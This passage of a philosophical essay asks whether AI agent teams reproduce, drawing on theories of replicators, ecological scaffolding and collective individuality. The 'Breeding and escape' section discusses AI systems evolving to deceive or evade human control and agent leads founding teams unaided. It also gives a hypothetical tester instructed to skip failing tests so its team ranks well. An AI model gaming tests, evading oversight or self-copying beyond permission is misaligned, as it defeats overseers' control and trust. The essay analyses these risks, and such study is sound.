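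The model's influence makes it harder to say how much the fork inherited. A new model might write longer repairs, or ignore an instruction that the old one followed. The owner could test this by running her own files and a rival team's files on both models and giving all four teams the same bugs. If the teams with the same files worked alike on either model, the files would explain most of their character. If the teams on the same model worked alike with either set of files, the fork's text would still come from the original configuration, but that configuration would explain little about how the fork works.

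On the replicator view, the owner who changed the model edited one line of the replicator, because the configuration names the model. Later copies will inherit the edit.

### Habits that no file records

The running repair team has learned things that its configuration doesn't contain. Biologists call the inheritance of traits acquired during an individual's life "Lamarckian". Dollimore thinks this happens in business, because a firm that learns something can change its routines. But Lamarckian inheritance requires a way to encode the acquired trait in a replicator that the next generation receives.

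The memory store can meet this requirement. The fork starts with an empty store, but the owner could read the old notes first and add a line to the tester's instructions, such as "run the login test twice before reporting a failure". She could also export the notes and load a copy into the fork's store. The notes would then be replicators in Dawkins's sense, even though they are not part of the configuration.

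Attaching the old store to the fork a month later would give the fork the old team's habits but leave its own files unchanged. Dollimore distinguishes inheritance from contagion, in which fleas, germs or ideas pass from one interactor to another without affecting the recipient's replicators. If the configuration is the fork's only replicator, sharing the store looks more like contagion.

Some habits are harder to fit in because there is no text to copy. Suppose the owner has noticed over several months that the lead makes better decisions when bug reports come with an error log, so she attaches one to each report. She does the same for the fork from its first day. The fork's lead now works in a way the original team arrived at slowly, and the reason isn't recorded in any of the fork's files.

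Biology has similar cases. Some animals use the same burrows for generations, and a burrow's features can affect the young without passing through their DNA. Sterelny, Michael Dickison and Kelly Smith widened the concept of a replicator to include such burrows and the songs birds learn, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The owner's way of writing bug reports could perhaps count as a replicator on the same grounds. Some supporters of developmental systems theory go further and deny that genes have any special role. They treat the whole cycle of development as what recurs, which blurs the distinction between replicators and interactors.

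If the critic counts only files as replicators, the theory does not cover some of the resemblance between the old team and the fork. But counting the owner's habits and the team's surroundings as replicators too makes it harder to argue that the files have descendants and the team does not.

Godfrey-Smith avoids the choice because he doesn't think evolution requires replicators. Offspring don't have to be exact copies, as long as they tend to resemble their parents. Biologists measure this tendency as heritability, written *h²*, which in a simple case is the slope of the line that predicts an offspring's trait from its parent's.

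For example, suppose that reviewers across many teams reject 20 per cent of repairs on average. Owners fork only a stricter group of teams, whose reviewers reject 30 per cent on average. If *h²* is 0.4 and nothing else changes the average, the forks should reject about 24 per cent:

20 + 0.4 × (30 − 20) = 24

The calculation is the same whether the resemblance comes from the files, the notes or the owner's habits. Perfect copying is the special case in which the slope is 1. We could therefore study running teams as parents and offspring without finding anything that passed unchanged between them. This removes one reason for saying that running teams can't reproduce, but it doesn't prove that they do, because we have to know which team is the parent of which before we can measure the slope.

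### Offspring made from parts of their parents

Griesemer thinks the replicator view leaves out too much. Godfrey-Smith reports that Griesemer defines reproduction as "multiplication with material overlap of propagules with developmental capacity". A propagule is a small part of a parent that grows into the offspring, such as a spore. Material overlap means the offspring is made from parts of its parents, rather than being a similar object made from other materials. Developmental capacity means the propagule can grow into something that can itself reproduce.

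In a 2005 paper quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Griesemer objects that a theory of replicators abstract enough to cover ideas as well as organisms can't include any concrete mechanism. Such a theory can imply that replicators and vehicles go together without explaining how one produces the other. It wouldn't even imply that genes are inside organisms.

His definition gives an odd result for Hal. Herb and Alice supplied none of Hal's matter, so on a strict reading they aren't his parents. Only the person who provided the egg could be a parent. A fork fits the definition even less well than Hal does, because no other team supplies anything like an egg.

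Copying a file does not move the matter that stores the original, so the fork fails the condition of material overlap even if both sets of files are on the same disk.

Moving data can be different, because moving a folder within one disk often changes only the computer's record of where the folder belongs. Suppose the owner of the repair team moved the memory store this way from the original team to the fork. The same area of disk might then serve first the original team and later the fork. If we also counted the store as part of the team, the fork would contain some of its parent's matter.

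But an online service may keep data on several machines and move it between them without notice. To move data from one disk to another, the service has to copy it and then delete the original. Whether the fork had a parent would then depend on which disk the service used, although the choice of disk would make no difference to how either team worked.

Transferring a running agent raises the same problem, because software normally saves the agent's state, sends a copy to another machine and restarts it there. Matter passes from one team to the other only if both use the same machine or someone physically moves the machine between them.

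A defender of Griesemer could relax the material overlap condition by counting an agent as the same part of a team if it keeps its history and unfinished work, whatever machine it runs on. A new team that began with a transferred coder would then start from a working part of the old one, which could matter for sub-teams. The fork would still fail the condition, because all its members start with empty histories.

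### Whether a new team develops

Griesemer's other condition, development, is easier for a fork to meet, or at least approach. The fork starts with its instructions and an empty memory store. After three months, it may have notes on unreliable tests, and the lead may have learned from them to send database problems to one coder with a particular set of warnings. These changes make the team better at its work, so they seem to count as development.

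Godfrey-Smith explains the condition more strictly, however. Living things have to develop the ability to reproduce, as a kitten does by maturing into a cat. By contrast, the owner can fork the new team as soon as she has saved it, before it has fixed any bugs. The team's experience may give her a better reason to copy it, but she could copy it from the start.

The condition makes more sense if what a team passes on includes its memory store. A team with no notes would have to mature before it could pass experience on to its offspring. But then the plain fork, which starts with an empty store, would not count as this kind of reproduction.

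Development is also different from simply having a history. Kittens go through much the same stages wherever they grow up. To test for development, the owner could make ten forks with empty stores and give each a similar workload. If they built up similar routines in a similar order, their files would seem to carry a capacity to develop in a particular way. If each fork's routines depended mainly on which bugs it met first, "learning" would be a better word than "development".

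In *Scaffolding individuality*, Griesemer and Shavit (2023) allow for a trade-off between the resources a propagule carries and the support it finds outside, so an offspring may depend heavily on its surroundings and still develop. The fork's reliance on Anthropic's service would therefore not count against calling it an offspring. For Griesemer, the main problem is that the fork contains no part of the original team.

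### The reply from retroviruses

Godfrey-Smith answers that retroviruses evolve without needing material overlap. He adds that nothing in the logic of Darwinism requires parents to supply matter. He also doubts that development is required, because viruses evolve and it would be a stretch to say that they develop.

This is a good reply if Griesemer's definition is meant to cover all the reproduction that matters to evolution, because HIV is a clear exception and one clear exception is enough to refute a definition that general.

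The reply is less decisive if Griesemer only wants to describe how organisms reproduce. Godfrey-Smith concedes that material overlap is important in many kinds of reproduction, that his list of exceptions is short, and that the exceptions depend on other things that do reproduce with material overlap. A retrovirus, for example, needs cells, and a new cell always contains matter from an old one. A defender of Griesemer could say that viruses have a place in evolution only because cells do.

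This would be hard to say about forks. The machines that run the repair team don't reproduce; people build them in factories. People do reproduce with material overlap, but if tracing the process back to them were enough, a bicycle would also qualify. A fork is therefore further from Griesemer's standard cases than a virus is. This makes forks unusual, but it doesn't show that they can't evolve, which was Godfrey-Smith's point.

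Griesemer is right that resemblance alone doesn't make one thing the parent of another. Swamp Infant resembles Hal perfectly and has no parents. But a causal link can distinguish a real offspring from a lookalike without the material overlap Griesemer wants, at least when the question is which team the fork came from. The fork's files contain the words they do because the owner's computer copied them from the original.

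### From a collection to a community

Griesemer and Shavit add a further requirement for groups. Before asking whether a group has offspring, they ask whether its members are organised closely enough for it to be the kind of thing that could. They describe an idealised three-stage sequence, though they accept that groups may develop in other ways.

In a *collection*, individuals coordinate only enough to get on with their own business. People crossing a street in opposite directions briefly form a collection when they all keep to the right. In a connected collection, or *conexus*, individuals cooperate because each needs the others to get what they want. One employee may work for pay and another for prestige, and neither needs to care about the firm. In a *community*, members work for a shared goal and depend on one another in so many ways that it makes little sense to divide up the benefits.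 For example, we don't ask how much of a sports team's victory each player received.

A connected collection becomes a community when some of its working relationships form a core that the others depend on. Changing a core relationship could then wreck the whole group, while changing a later one might do little harm. Griesemer and Shavit loosely compare the sequence to a progression from individual selection, through multilevel selection of the first kind, to the second kind, in which groups have offspring groups. They leave open whether humans and AI systems are now going through such a transition.

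Even a well-organised group may not be a candidate for reproduction. Beetles that gather to feed on the same leaves form a "trait group", which affects how its members fare but breaks up before they mate. Griesemer and Shavit contrast trait groups with "demic" communities, which can give rise to new groups through migration or by recolonising a place where an earlier group has died out. Only demic communities are candidates for reproduction at the group level.

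The repair team is at least a connected collection, because the coders need the tester and the reviewer needs work to review. It is harder to say whether it is a community. Its members share a task only because their instructions assign it, and it is unclear whether they have anything like the sense of belonging that Griesemer and Shavit associate with human communities. It is easier to test how much the members depend on one another. The owner could remove the reviewer for a week and see whether the repairs got slightly worse or the rest of the team's routines stopped working.

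If the team did qualify, it would still have to send out a part of itself that could rebuild the whole. Griesemer and Shavit illustrate this with an early farming society of hunters, gatherers, farmers and shamans. One migrant couldn't found another such society, because nobody knows every role or how all the roles fit together. The founding group might need at least one person of each type and enough of their existing ways of working together. It might also need people with extra skills, such as farmers who could build fences as well as till the soil.

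Griesemer and Shavit say that a community has to send out a package larger than one member because no single migrant can carry even a symbolic representation of the whole. The repair team differs from this society because its four files symbolically represent every role and the rules for passing work between roles, and an engineer can send the files anywhere in a second. This reason for requiring a group of migrants therefore doesn't apply to anything in those files.

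It still applies to what the files leave out. If the repair team works well because its members have built up routines across their notes, histories and unfinished jobs, copying the instructions won't transfer those routines. The fork will have to develop its own, which may be different. To meet Griesemer and Shavit's requirement as they intend it, the owner would have to start the second team with a working group from the first, including a lead, a coder, a tester and a reviewer that had already worked together.

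## The view that outside conditions can make teams reproduce

Griesemer and Shavit expect a reproducing group to send out a part of itself that can rebuild the whole. The repair team cannot do this. But a group may not need this ability if its surroundings keep groups apart and restock empty places from full ones. Andrew Black, Pierrick Bourrat and Paul Rainey proposed this idea in 2020 to explain how groups of cells became organisms, and they call such surroundings an ecological scaffold.

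*Individuality Through Ecology* (Bourrat, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) defines an ecological scaffold as a structure in the environment that lets individuals at one level have Darwinian properties (separateness, reproduction and heredity) at a higher level. In the paper's main example, the individuals are cells, which already divide by themselves, and the scaffold makes *groups* of cells reproduce as well. The scaffold may be temporary. "Scaffold" has a different meaning in "scaffolded reproducer", a term that applies to a virus because a cell's machinery copies it, whereas an ecological scaffold need not copy anything.

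Groups have to reproduce before selection among them can produce anything, so such selection can't explain how group reproduction began, even though reproduction by a whole group is complicated enough to suggest it. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, objects that this explanation makes a trait the cause of its own evolution. The theory avoids the circularity by proposing that the environment first supplies a crude form of group reproduction, from which selection among groups can start.

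### Patches, cells and a deadline

Bourrat (2022), in *Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality by Endogenization of Scaffolded Properties*, summarises the 2020 model. The environment consists of patches, each with limited food. A single cell lands on a patch and divides, as do its descendants. The cells can't move to another patch while they grow, so those on each patch form a separate group even though they don't stick together.

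If the cells in a patch use up the food before a set time, *T*, they all die, which amounts to the death of a group. At time *T*, the surviving groups send out cells to found new groups, which is the birth of a group. A patch with more cells has more chances to do this. Each new group starts from one cell, and because of this bottleneck its members begin nearly identical and resemble the group their founder came from.

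Suppose each patch has food for 1,000 divisions. Slow cells divide once a day and fast cells twice. After four days, one fast cell has become 256 and one slow cell has become 16, so the fast group founds far more new groups if dispersal happens then. If dispersal happens after seven days, the fast cells have already died, having run out of food on the fifth day, while the slow group has 128 living cells to send out.

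These illustrative figures show why the model's result depends on *T*. Fast cells always outgrow slow ones on the same patch, but when *T* is long enough, slow cells take over the population because groups of fast cells tend to die before they can found new groups. Groups reproduce because of the edges of the patches, the limited food and the timing of dispersal, since the cells themselves have no means of making a group reproduce.

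Rainey gives a more natural example. Bacteria in a pond need oxygen, which is plentiful only at the surface, and they can stay there by forming a mat around a reed. The reeds are too far apart for the mats to merge. When a mat eventually grows too heavy and sinks, cells from another mat can settle on the empty reed. Bourrat and colleagues suggest tidal pools as another possible case, since the tide refills them and carries some cells from one to another. They admit that real cases are hard to find, because a scaffold tends to disappear once groups no longer need it. This is a weakness if the theory is meant to describe the distant past, but it matters less for agent teams, whose surroundings we can inspect.

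Experimenters can also build a scaffold. Rainey reports an experiment with two strains of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green. The experimenters put an equal mixture into each of 60 small wells. Every 48 hours they discarded 30 of the communities and started 60 new ones on a fresh plate, using two samples of about 100 cells from each community they kept. In one version they kept the communities whose mixture was closest to equal, which therefore looked yellow, and in the other they chose at random.

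Green cells grow slightly faster than yellow ones, and after 35 rounds of random choice, every community was entirely green. Communities that the experimenters had selected for yellow still contained both strains. Selection among communities had outweighed selection among cells, although no community had divided or founded another without the experimenters' help.

A yellow community did not reliably produce yellow offspring, at least at first, because a small sample could easily contain too many cells of one colour. Rainey expects that further selection would favour mutants that made offspring resemble their parents more reliably, such as red cells that attach to green ones. Models support this expectation, but the experiment he reports did not test it.

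### Darwinian-like groups

The mixed communities vary, some have more offspring than others, and the offspring resemble their parents to some extent. Bourrat thinks this is too little to make a group a Darwinian individual, because almost any set of reproducing things meets the same conditions. For example, some herds of deer are faster than others, fast herds lose fewer deer to predators, and their young are fast too. But this may be only because each deer is fast, in which case the herd contributes nothing.

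He therefore separates three cases. A group is *pseudo-Darwinian* if it meets the conditions only because an observer chose to treat its members as a group. It is *Darwinian-like* if something in the environment makes it meet them, as the patches do for the cells. It is *Darwinian* if its own mechanisms make it meet them, and those mechanisms keep working through at least some changes in its surroundings.

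We could make a pseudo-Darwinian "team" by picking one agent from each of five unrelated teams and adding up their results. The repair team is different because its rules for passing work connect its members whether or not anyone is studying them, but those rules don't make a second repair team.

Bourrat quotes a more lenient view from the philosopher Ellen Clarke, who suggests that outside mechanisms may be enough, especially early on, if they are stable enough for their effects to be heritable. He replies that a group that depends entirely on its surroundings could vanish after a small change in them. In the patch model, letting cells move freely would be such a change. Fast cells could then leave before their food ran out and would soon take over, and the groups would dissolve.

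This reply supports a distinction between robust and fragile reproduction, but it does not show that fragile reproduction fails to count as reproduction. Bourrat grants that the groups on the patches vary, differ in their number of offspring and pass on their traits, so even the groups he calls "Darwinian-like" have offspring that can be counted.

### Removing the scaffold

Bourrat calls the change from Darwinian-like to Darwinian *endogenisation*. The group develops its own properties that do what the scaffold did. He illustrates this with a computer model of 200 patches in which slow-growing cells are also sticky, as they might be if they spent resources on making glue. Sticky cells tend to stay on their patch, and they make it harder for other cells to settle there. At fixed intervals, a patch whose cells are slow and sticky enough can send one out to found a new group.

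Growth rates in the model run from 0 to 2 and start at about 1. When cells could move between patches at any time, the average growth rate always rose to nearly 2. When a barrier stopped them from moving except at fixed intervals, the average usually fell below 0.3. In other runs, Bourrat kept the barrier for the first 1,500 of 30,000 cell generations and then removed it. If the intervals were short and the patches could support only a few cells, growth stayed below 0.5 after the barrier was gone. With longer intervals and larger groups, the cells went back to growing fast.

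In the runs where growth stayed slow, the glue had replaced the barrier. A cell that mutated to grow slightly faster was also slightly less sticky, and its descendants tended to exhaust the patch before they could benefit from leaving it. Bourrat describes these results as preliminary. He also built the link between growth and stickiness into the model. The groups still relied on another part of the scaffold, the regular opportunities to send out a founder, which continued after he removed the barrier.

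*Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality* (Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues, 2024) specifies more exactly when a trait will outlast the conditions that produced it. In the model, each patch starts with *R* units of resources. Each time a particle, such as a cell, uses one unit, it either duplicates or leaves for an empty patch. When the resources run out, every particle on the patch dies and the patch's resources are replenished.

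In the simplest version, a particle has a fixed probability of duplicating. The best probability depends on *R*, so when the patches change size, the population evolves towards the new best value and keeps nothing from the old conditions.

In the other version, a particle's chance of duplicating depends on whether it is alone. A lone particle duplicates with probability *θ*, and a particle with others present duplicates with probability 1 − *θ*. At *θ* = 0.5, the presence of others makes no difference. At *θ* = 1, a lone particle always duplicates and one of the resulting pair always leaves, so the patch sends out one particle for every two units of resources. A patch of 100 units then produces 50 dispersers, the maximum possible.

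In patches of 100 units, the population has two stable states, at *θ* values of about 0.41 and 1. Between these values, particles send out fewer dispersers, with the low point at about 0.66. A population that starts at 0.5 evolves down to 0.41 and can't reach 1 by small mutations, because each step towards 0.66 reduces the number of dispersers. In patches of 20 units there is no such dip, and selection raises *θ* to 1.

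The simulation starts with large patches, switches to small ones for a while, and then switches back. If the population has crossed the valley by then, it rises to 1 and stays there. If the large patches return too soon, it falls back to 0.41. When the small patches last for an intermediate time, the outcome varies from run to run because mutations are random.

Lasting change therefore requires a valley in the original environment and a scaffold that removes it and stays in place until the population is past it. Differences between places can have the same effect as changes over time. When Doulcier and colleagues simulated a range of patches from rich to poor, coordinated particles evolved only in fairly poor patches, below about 39 units but still large enough to live on. These particles then spread back into the rich patches and displaced the particles there. Doulcier and colleagues call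 the places where this can start "Goldilocks zones".

The result has two limits that matter for agent teams. First, the groups in the main model contain only one or two particles at a time, and the effect tends to disappear when groups become large. Second, "lifting the scaffold" only returns the patches to their old size. The patches remain, and a single particle still founds each group. The model shows that a trait can survive a change in the conditions that favoured it, but it does not show that groups can reproduce without any outside structure.

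### A platform that replaces its worst teams

A software platform could do for agent teams roughly what the experimenters did for the bacteria. It might have places for sixty repair teams, each starting with a different configuration. Every Sunday it would rank the teams by how many of their repairs still work, close the worst ten, and replace them with one copy of each of the best ten. Each copy would get the same files as the original team and an empty memory store.

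| Function | In the patch model | On the platform | What would count as a team taking it over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping groups apart | Growing cells can't cross between patches | Each team has its own sandbox and memory store | Its agents protect their notes and turn away outside agents, even in a shared workspace |
| Limiting resources | Each patch has a fixed amount of food | Each team has a weekly budget for running the model | The lead rations its spending when there is no cap |
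| Ending groups | Cells die when the food runs out | The platform closes the worst ten | Teams fail because they lose work to other teams, with nobody closing them |
| Founding groups | A cell reaches an empty patch and divides | The platform copies the files and starts a session | A member of the old team starts the new one |
| Making offspring resemble parents | The founder's descendants inherit its growth rate | The platform copies the files exactly | The old team checks the new one and corrects mistakes in the copy |

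The platform performs every function in the table, so in Bourrat's terms the teams are at most Darwinian-like. Their agents are also more dependent than the cells in the patch model, which keep dividing whatever happens to the patches. An agent on the platform produces no further agents unless software starts them. The platform is therefore both an ecological scaffold for the teams and part of the outside machinery that makes them scaffolded reproducers. These two roles are easy to confuse because one company would probably perform both.

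The weekly budget can produce something like the advantage of slow cells. A lead that gives every bug to many agents at once may finish more repairs on Monday but run out of money on Thursday and have a low total by Sunday. A more frugal lead would then leave more copies. But this case lacks the conflict that makes the patch model interesting, because the agents in one team don't multiply at one another's expense. That conflict would require agents that could start copies of themselves from a shared budget. Agents that did so freely would crowd out the rest of their team and exhaust its budget, while teams of more restrained agents would survive to Sunday.

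The platform also needs a source of variation. If one configuration is always the best and nobody edits anything, its copies double each week for the first four weeks, from one to sixteen. After that they gain ten places a week, and by the ninth week they fill all sixty. Replacement continues every Sunday, but selection has no effect because the teams are identical. To prevent this, owners would have to keep editing the teams, or the platform would have to alter some of the copies.

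The company could test whether the teams had taken anything over by stopping the Sunday replacements for three months. Ordinary teams would go on repairing software, and any place that fell empty would stay empty. But if some leads had permission to create agents and start sessions, and used it to set up full teams from their own files when they had too much work, their teams would have taken over the founding of new groups. They would still need Anthropic's service, or one like it, to run the new agents. A team can therefore stop depending on an ecological scaffold and still be a scaffolded reproducer, as a virus is.

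A trait would be harder to lock in on the platform than in the models. Suppose small budgets had favoured teams whose agents wait for one another, and the company then raised the budgets. A population of cells in a similar position might be unable to go back, because every small step would make it worse off. An owner can avoid those intermediate steps by rewriting all four files in an afternoon, as a single edit. The waiting would persist only if owners made small edits or nobody thought of the alternative.

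### Rainey on humans and AI

Rainey has applied ecological scaffolding directly to AI, though mostly to partnerships between AI and people. In the 2023 paper he first considers groups made only of people. A government could assign everyone to a group, forbid them to change groups or have children outside their own, and replace unsuccessful groups by splitting successful ones in two. Selection would then act on the groups for as long as the government enforced the rules. Rainey thinks there is almost no chance that the groups would come to enforce the rules themselves, because individuals would gain too much by breaking them.

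Rainey thinks a partnership between a person and an AI device is much more likely to become a unit of selection. People reproduce and devices do not, but a society could require every child to receive a device with the contents of the parents' device copied onto it. Person and device would then pass to the next generation together, and selection could act on the pair. This already happens in part when parents hand down a phone with its applications still on it. Rainey expects that continued selection would make each partner more dependent on the other, until the rule was no longer necessary. Rainey and Hochberg (2025), in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, likewise argue that growing interdependence could turn the two into a single unit of selection.

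Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, distinguishes cases that the earlier argument could conflate. A large AI system that many people use may alter selection by affecting who prospers and who has children, and it may improve from one version to the next. But it persists without having descendants, and its users don't pass on a joint human-AI unit, so the composite of person and AI doesn't reproduce. The composite could reproduce if AI systems formed reproducing lineages of their own and became tied to people, or if people reliably passed on AI systems to their children, as in the example of the devices.

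The contrast is useful for agent teams because many things that affect their success produce no new teams. If Anthropic improves the model that the repair team runs on, the team may overtake its rivals, but no team has had offspring. Nor does any team have offspring if the platform publishes a ranking, or if it closes the worst ten teams and leaves their places empty. If the platform fills those places with teams that an engineer has written from scratch, the new teams don't descend from the successful ones. The platform has to copy the best teams to create what Rainey calls a parent–offspring map, a regular connection between each new unit and the one it came from.

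His closest example to an agent team is a business. Firms compete and differ from one another, but he says they don't ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. If a firm's routines, training methods and accumulated knowledge were stored in a portable AI system, someone could copy the system to a new place and recruit new people around it, which could produce a descendant firm that resembled the first. The repair team's files are already portable, and a team needs no recruits beyond the agents the files describe.

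So the main lesson also applies to teams made only of AI. A rule that reliably copies the unit can give it offspring, even if the rule comes from outside and no part of the unit has anything like a germline. Rainey's account of how the partnership would develop carries over less well. In his example, human births supply a lineage and a timetable, and the copying of the device follows them. An AI team has no member that already reproduces on its own. It also doesn't start with two partners whose interests must be aligned, since the platform copies the coders' file and the reviewer's file together every time. Conflict could arise if users copied single role files into other teams, because a file might then spread without benefiting the team it came from.

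For the same reason, Rainey's warning about subordination does not apply to such a team. He compares people in a human-AI composite to mitochondria, which lost their independence to the cell, but the repair team's reviewer was never independent.

Rainey acknowledges that AI blurs the line between evolution and design and so makes it harder to say what counts as reproduction. On the platform, the line is clear when software copies a file without changing it. It becomes less clear the more an engineer rewrites each copy before starting it.

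### Breeding and escape

If people run the platform, they decide which teams it copies. A dispute in *PNAS* in 2026 concerned how much this sort of control matters. It began in April with *Evolvable AI*, in which the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned about AI systems that can undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens. They draw on decades of digital evolution experiments, in which even very simple replicating programs have developed cheating and parasitism.

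The weekly platform is a breeder scenario. It would become more like an ecosystem if teams could start new teams without permission and the teams that obtained the most computing power left the most descendants.

Stuff, a technology magazine, reports that Müller and colleagues accept that breeder-like control makes catastrophe less likely. But they don't think breeding is safe, for a reason given in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Farmers have bred animals for traits that don't help with escape, so domestic animals have become easier to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could make a system better at deceiving people. Müller and colleagues add that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction favours whatever evades it, much as antibiotics favour resistant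 bacteria. They want complete, central human control over the reproduction of AI systems.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is less worried. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), he argues that before fearing a superintelligent machine, we should ask whether it evolved by natural selection, a brutal competition that tends to produce selfish creatures. The essay discusses *The Selfish Machine?*, a paper he wrote with Simon Friederich in response to the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection would give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, Boudry and Friederich proposed that AI might stay under human control if people direct its evolution from the top down, as breeders do.

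Müller and colleagues argued against that position in their paper, and Boudry replied in *PNAS* in July with *Domesticated, not feral: Why evolvable AI is not yet a Darwinian threat*. The reply condenses a longer essay, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, as he explains in *What Does AI Want?*. The "not yet" in the reply's title leaves open the possibility that the threat will arise later. In Quillette's *Why AI is not about to go feral* (2026), Boudry agrees with Müller and colleagues that the debate about AI risk needs more evolutionary thinking and concentrates too much on the moment when AI reaches human-level intelligence.

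The disagreement is mainly about where selection leads. Boudry's comparison with domestication suggests that developers can choose docile AI, as breeders can choose docile dogs. Müller and colleagues think that developers will be choosing something else. Their worry could come true on the platform even if no team ever escaped. Suppose the platform ranked teams by how many tests their software passed, and one owner had told the tester to skip any test that failed twice. That team would rank well, and the platform would copy the instruction every Sunday. The company would be breeding worse teams despite having complete control over copying.

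The copies are still offspring of the teams they came from, even when a person chooses what to copy. The same is true of apple trees grown from cuttings. Both sides in *PNAS* use language consistent with this. Describing a "breeder" who controls reproduction implies that reproduction occurs, and domestic animals have young just as feral ones do.

However, a definition can require that systems control their own copying. The blog post *Is evolvable AI a threat?* describes evolvable AI as systems that can make copies of themselves autonomously, pass on traits and undergo some form of natural selection. The platform's teams would not meet this definition, since they don't copy themselves. Müller and colleagues use a broader definition, which covers systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, so it matters less who does the copying. Someone who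 adopts the narrow definition may conclude that AI does not reproduce yet, but it follows only that AI doesn't reproduce unaided.

Livestock also differ from the platform's teams in having their own reproductive machinery. A farmer chooses which cows breed, but the herd could go on breeding if the farmer left the gate open and went away. The platform both chooses the teams and copies them, so no new teams would appear if its owners went away. In Bourrat's terms, cattle are Darwinian individuals under human direction, while the platform's teams are Darwinian-like.

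This gives Boudry some support for now, because a cow can already reproduce, while a team would have to acquire a way of founding teams before it could go feral. It also shows that the change that would matter most is letting leads create agents and start sessions. A company might do this only to save its engineers some work, but the leads would then perform the step that the platform used to perform.

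## Does the team reproduce, or only its members?

Suppose the owner lets the lead of the five-agent repair team start sessions, and the lead sets up a second team of five when bug reports pile up. We could say that the team has reproduced, or just that there are now ten agents, which happen to work in two groups. Biologists face the same choice when they describe herds, colonies and even bodies.

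### A herd that grows and splits

A herd of buffalo grows for some years and then splits in two. Godfrey-Smith asks whether the herd has reproduced or only the buffalo have. Saying that the buffalo had calves and later walked off in two directions seems to cover everything that happened. But he warns that if this means only the buffalo reproduced, the same reasoning would apply to us. A human being is a collection of cells, so we could equally say that the birth of a child is only the reproduction of cells, which then take up a certain arrangement. Anyone who denies that herds reproduce therefore needs a reason that doesn't also rule out people.

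He thinks a group doesn't necessarily reproduce just because its members do. At least ten species of goby, a small fish, share holes in the sand with shrimp. Both the fish and the shrimp breed, but he thinks it would be a stretch to say that the partnership does. Lichens, which are partnerships between a fungus and algae, are a stronger case of group reproduction, because some of them release packets that contain both partners. The fungus may also release its own spores, which form a new lichen only if they meet suitable algae.

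Agent teams, like lichens, can spread as a whole or through a single member. An owner who forks the repair team copies all four files together, much as a lichen's packet carries both partners. A stranger who copies only the reviewer's file and uses it with his own coders is doing something closer to spreading a fungal spore, which travels without its partner. The new team may or may not resemble the old one, depending on the coders.

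For the herd, "only the members reproduce" is at least a complete account, because buffalo have calves. The repair team's agents have no machinery of their own for making more agents, so a sceptic needs a different account, perhaps that four files now exist in two places and "the team" is just our name for the group. But the files also record how the agents are grouped, so anyone who copies the set copies the team's organisation too. A herd that splits need not pass on its organisation in this way. Even if the new herd is organised like the old one, that may be only because buffalo everywhere form herds of that sort.

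### Three marks of reproduction by a collective

*Individuals* describes three marks that distinguish clear cases of reproduction by a collective from doubtful ones.

A *bottleneck* is a narrow stage in the life cycle, sometimes as narrow as a single cell. It helps to distinguish reproduction from growth, because the organism has to develop all over again afterwards. It also lets small changes have large effects. A mutation in one skin cell, among the roughly ten trillion cells of an adult human, reaches only that cell's descendants. If the same mutation is present in a fertilised egg, every cell in the body inherits it, and it can alter several organs as they form.

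A bottleneck also removes differences that have built up among the parts. Godfrey-Smith works through an example with his figure of 1.8 new single-letter mutations per cell division. Two cells in one body, each 40 divisions away from their common ancestor, should differ by about 144 mutations:

1.8 × 40 × 2 = 144

A child grows from one cell, so its own cells start without such differences between them.

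In *reproductive specialisation*, only some members of a collective can found a new one. Most human cells can divide, but only those that produce eggs and sperm can naturally give rise to another human. In a honey-bee colony, the queen and the drones reproduce while the female workers do not. Many other bees lack this division, so it is less natural to treat their groups as reproducing units.

*Integration* is how far the members work as one unit. Ereshefsky and Pedroso (2012), in *Biological individuality*, list three things Godfrey-Smith includes in it: division of labour outside reproduction, a maintained boundary with the environment, and how much the parts need one another to survive. A highly integrated collective usually has reproductive specialisation too, but a collective can have one without the other.

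The first two marks also limit competition among the parts. The cells in a body vary, multiply and pass on their traits, so they could evolve in ways that harm the body. But a bottleneck leaves little variation among them for selection to act on, and a cell that outgrows its neighbours gains no lasting advantage unless its descendants include eggs or sperm. *Individuals* describes such cells as partly "de-Darwinized". Dennett, in his review of Godfrey-Smith's book, adds that a cell's chance of contributing to the next generation depends on its location in the body, not its intrinsic qualities. The exception is cancer, in which cells compete again. The biologist Richard Michod (2022) counts a separate germ line and the policing of cells among the first true functions of a group as a whole.

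Godfrey-Smith gives each mark a rough score of 0, 1/2 or 1, and uses the three scores to place cases such as oaks, *Volvox carteri* and slime moulds in a three-dimensional space. Any branch of an oak can produce pollen and seeds, so oaks have much less reproductive specialisation than we do. *Volvox carteri* is an alga that forms colonies in which some cells swim and others reproduce. Slime moulds spend much of their lives as separate amoebae in the soil. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of them gather into a slug. The slug crawls to a suitable place and grows into a stalked structure that releases some of the cells as spores.

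The table gives a number where Godfrey-Smith's description, or Ereshefsky and Pedroso's account of it, settles one, and a comparison elsewhere.

| Case | Bottleneck | Reproductive specialisation | Integration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 (one cell) | 1 | 1 |
| Oak | 1 (one cell) | Much lower than in humans | 1 |
| Aspen growing new trunks from its roots | 1/2 (narrow, but wider than one cell) | Similar to the oak | Similar to the oak |
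| *Volvox carteri* | 1 (one cell) | Separate swimming and reproductive cells | 1/2 |
| Slime mould | 0 (many cells gather) | 1/2 | Fairly tight, but temporary |
| Buffalo herd | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This answers Godfrey-Smith's own warning. Humans and herds are both collections of things that reproduce, but they are at opposite corners of the space, so we can doubt that herds reproduce without doubting that humans do.

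### Scores for the repair team

*Individuals* offers the marks only for collective reproducers. The repair team is not currently one, because its agents are not simple reproducers, so we can score it only by supposing that it is. We also have to suppose that its members can found teams. In an ordinary fork, the owner founds the new team, so the agents have no reproductive division of labour to measure.

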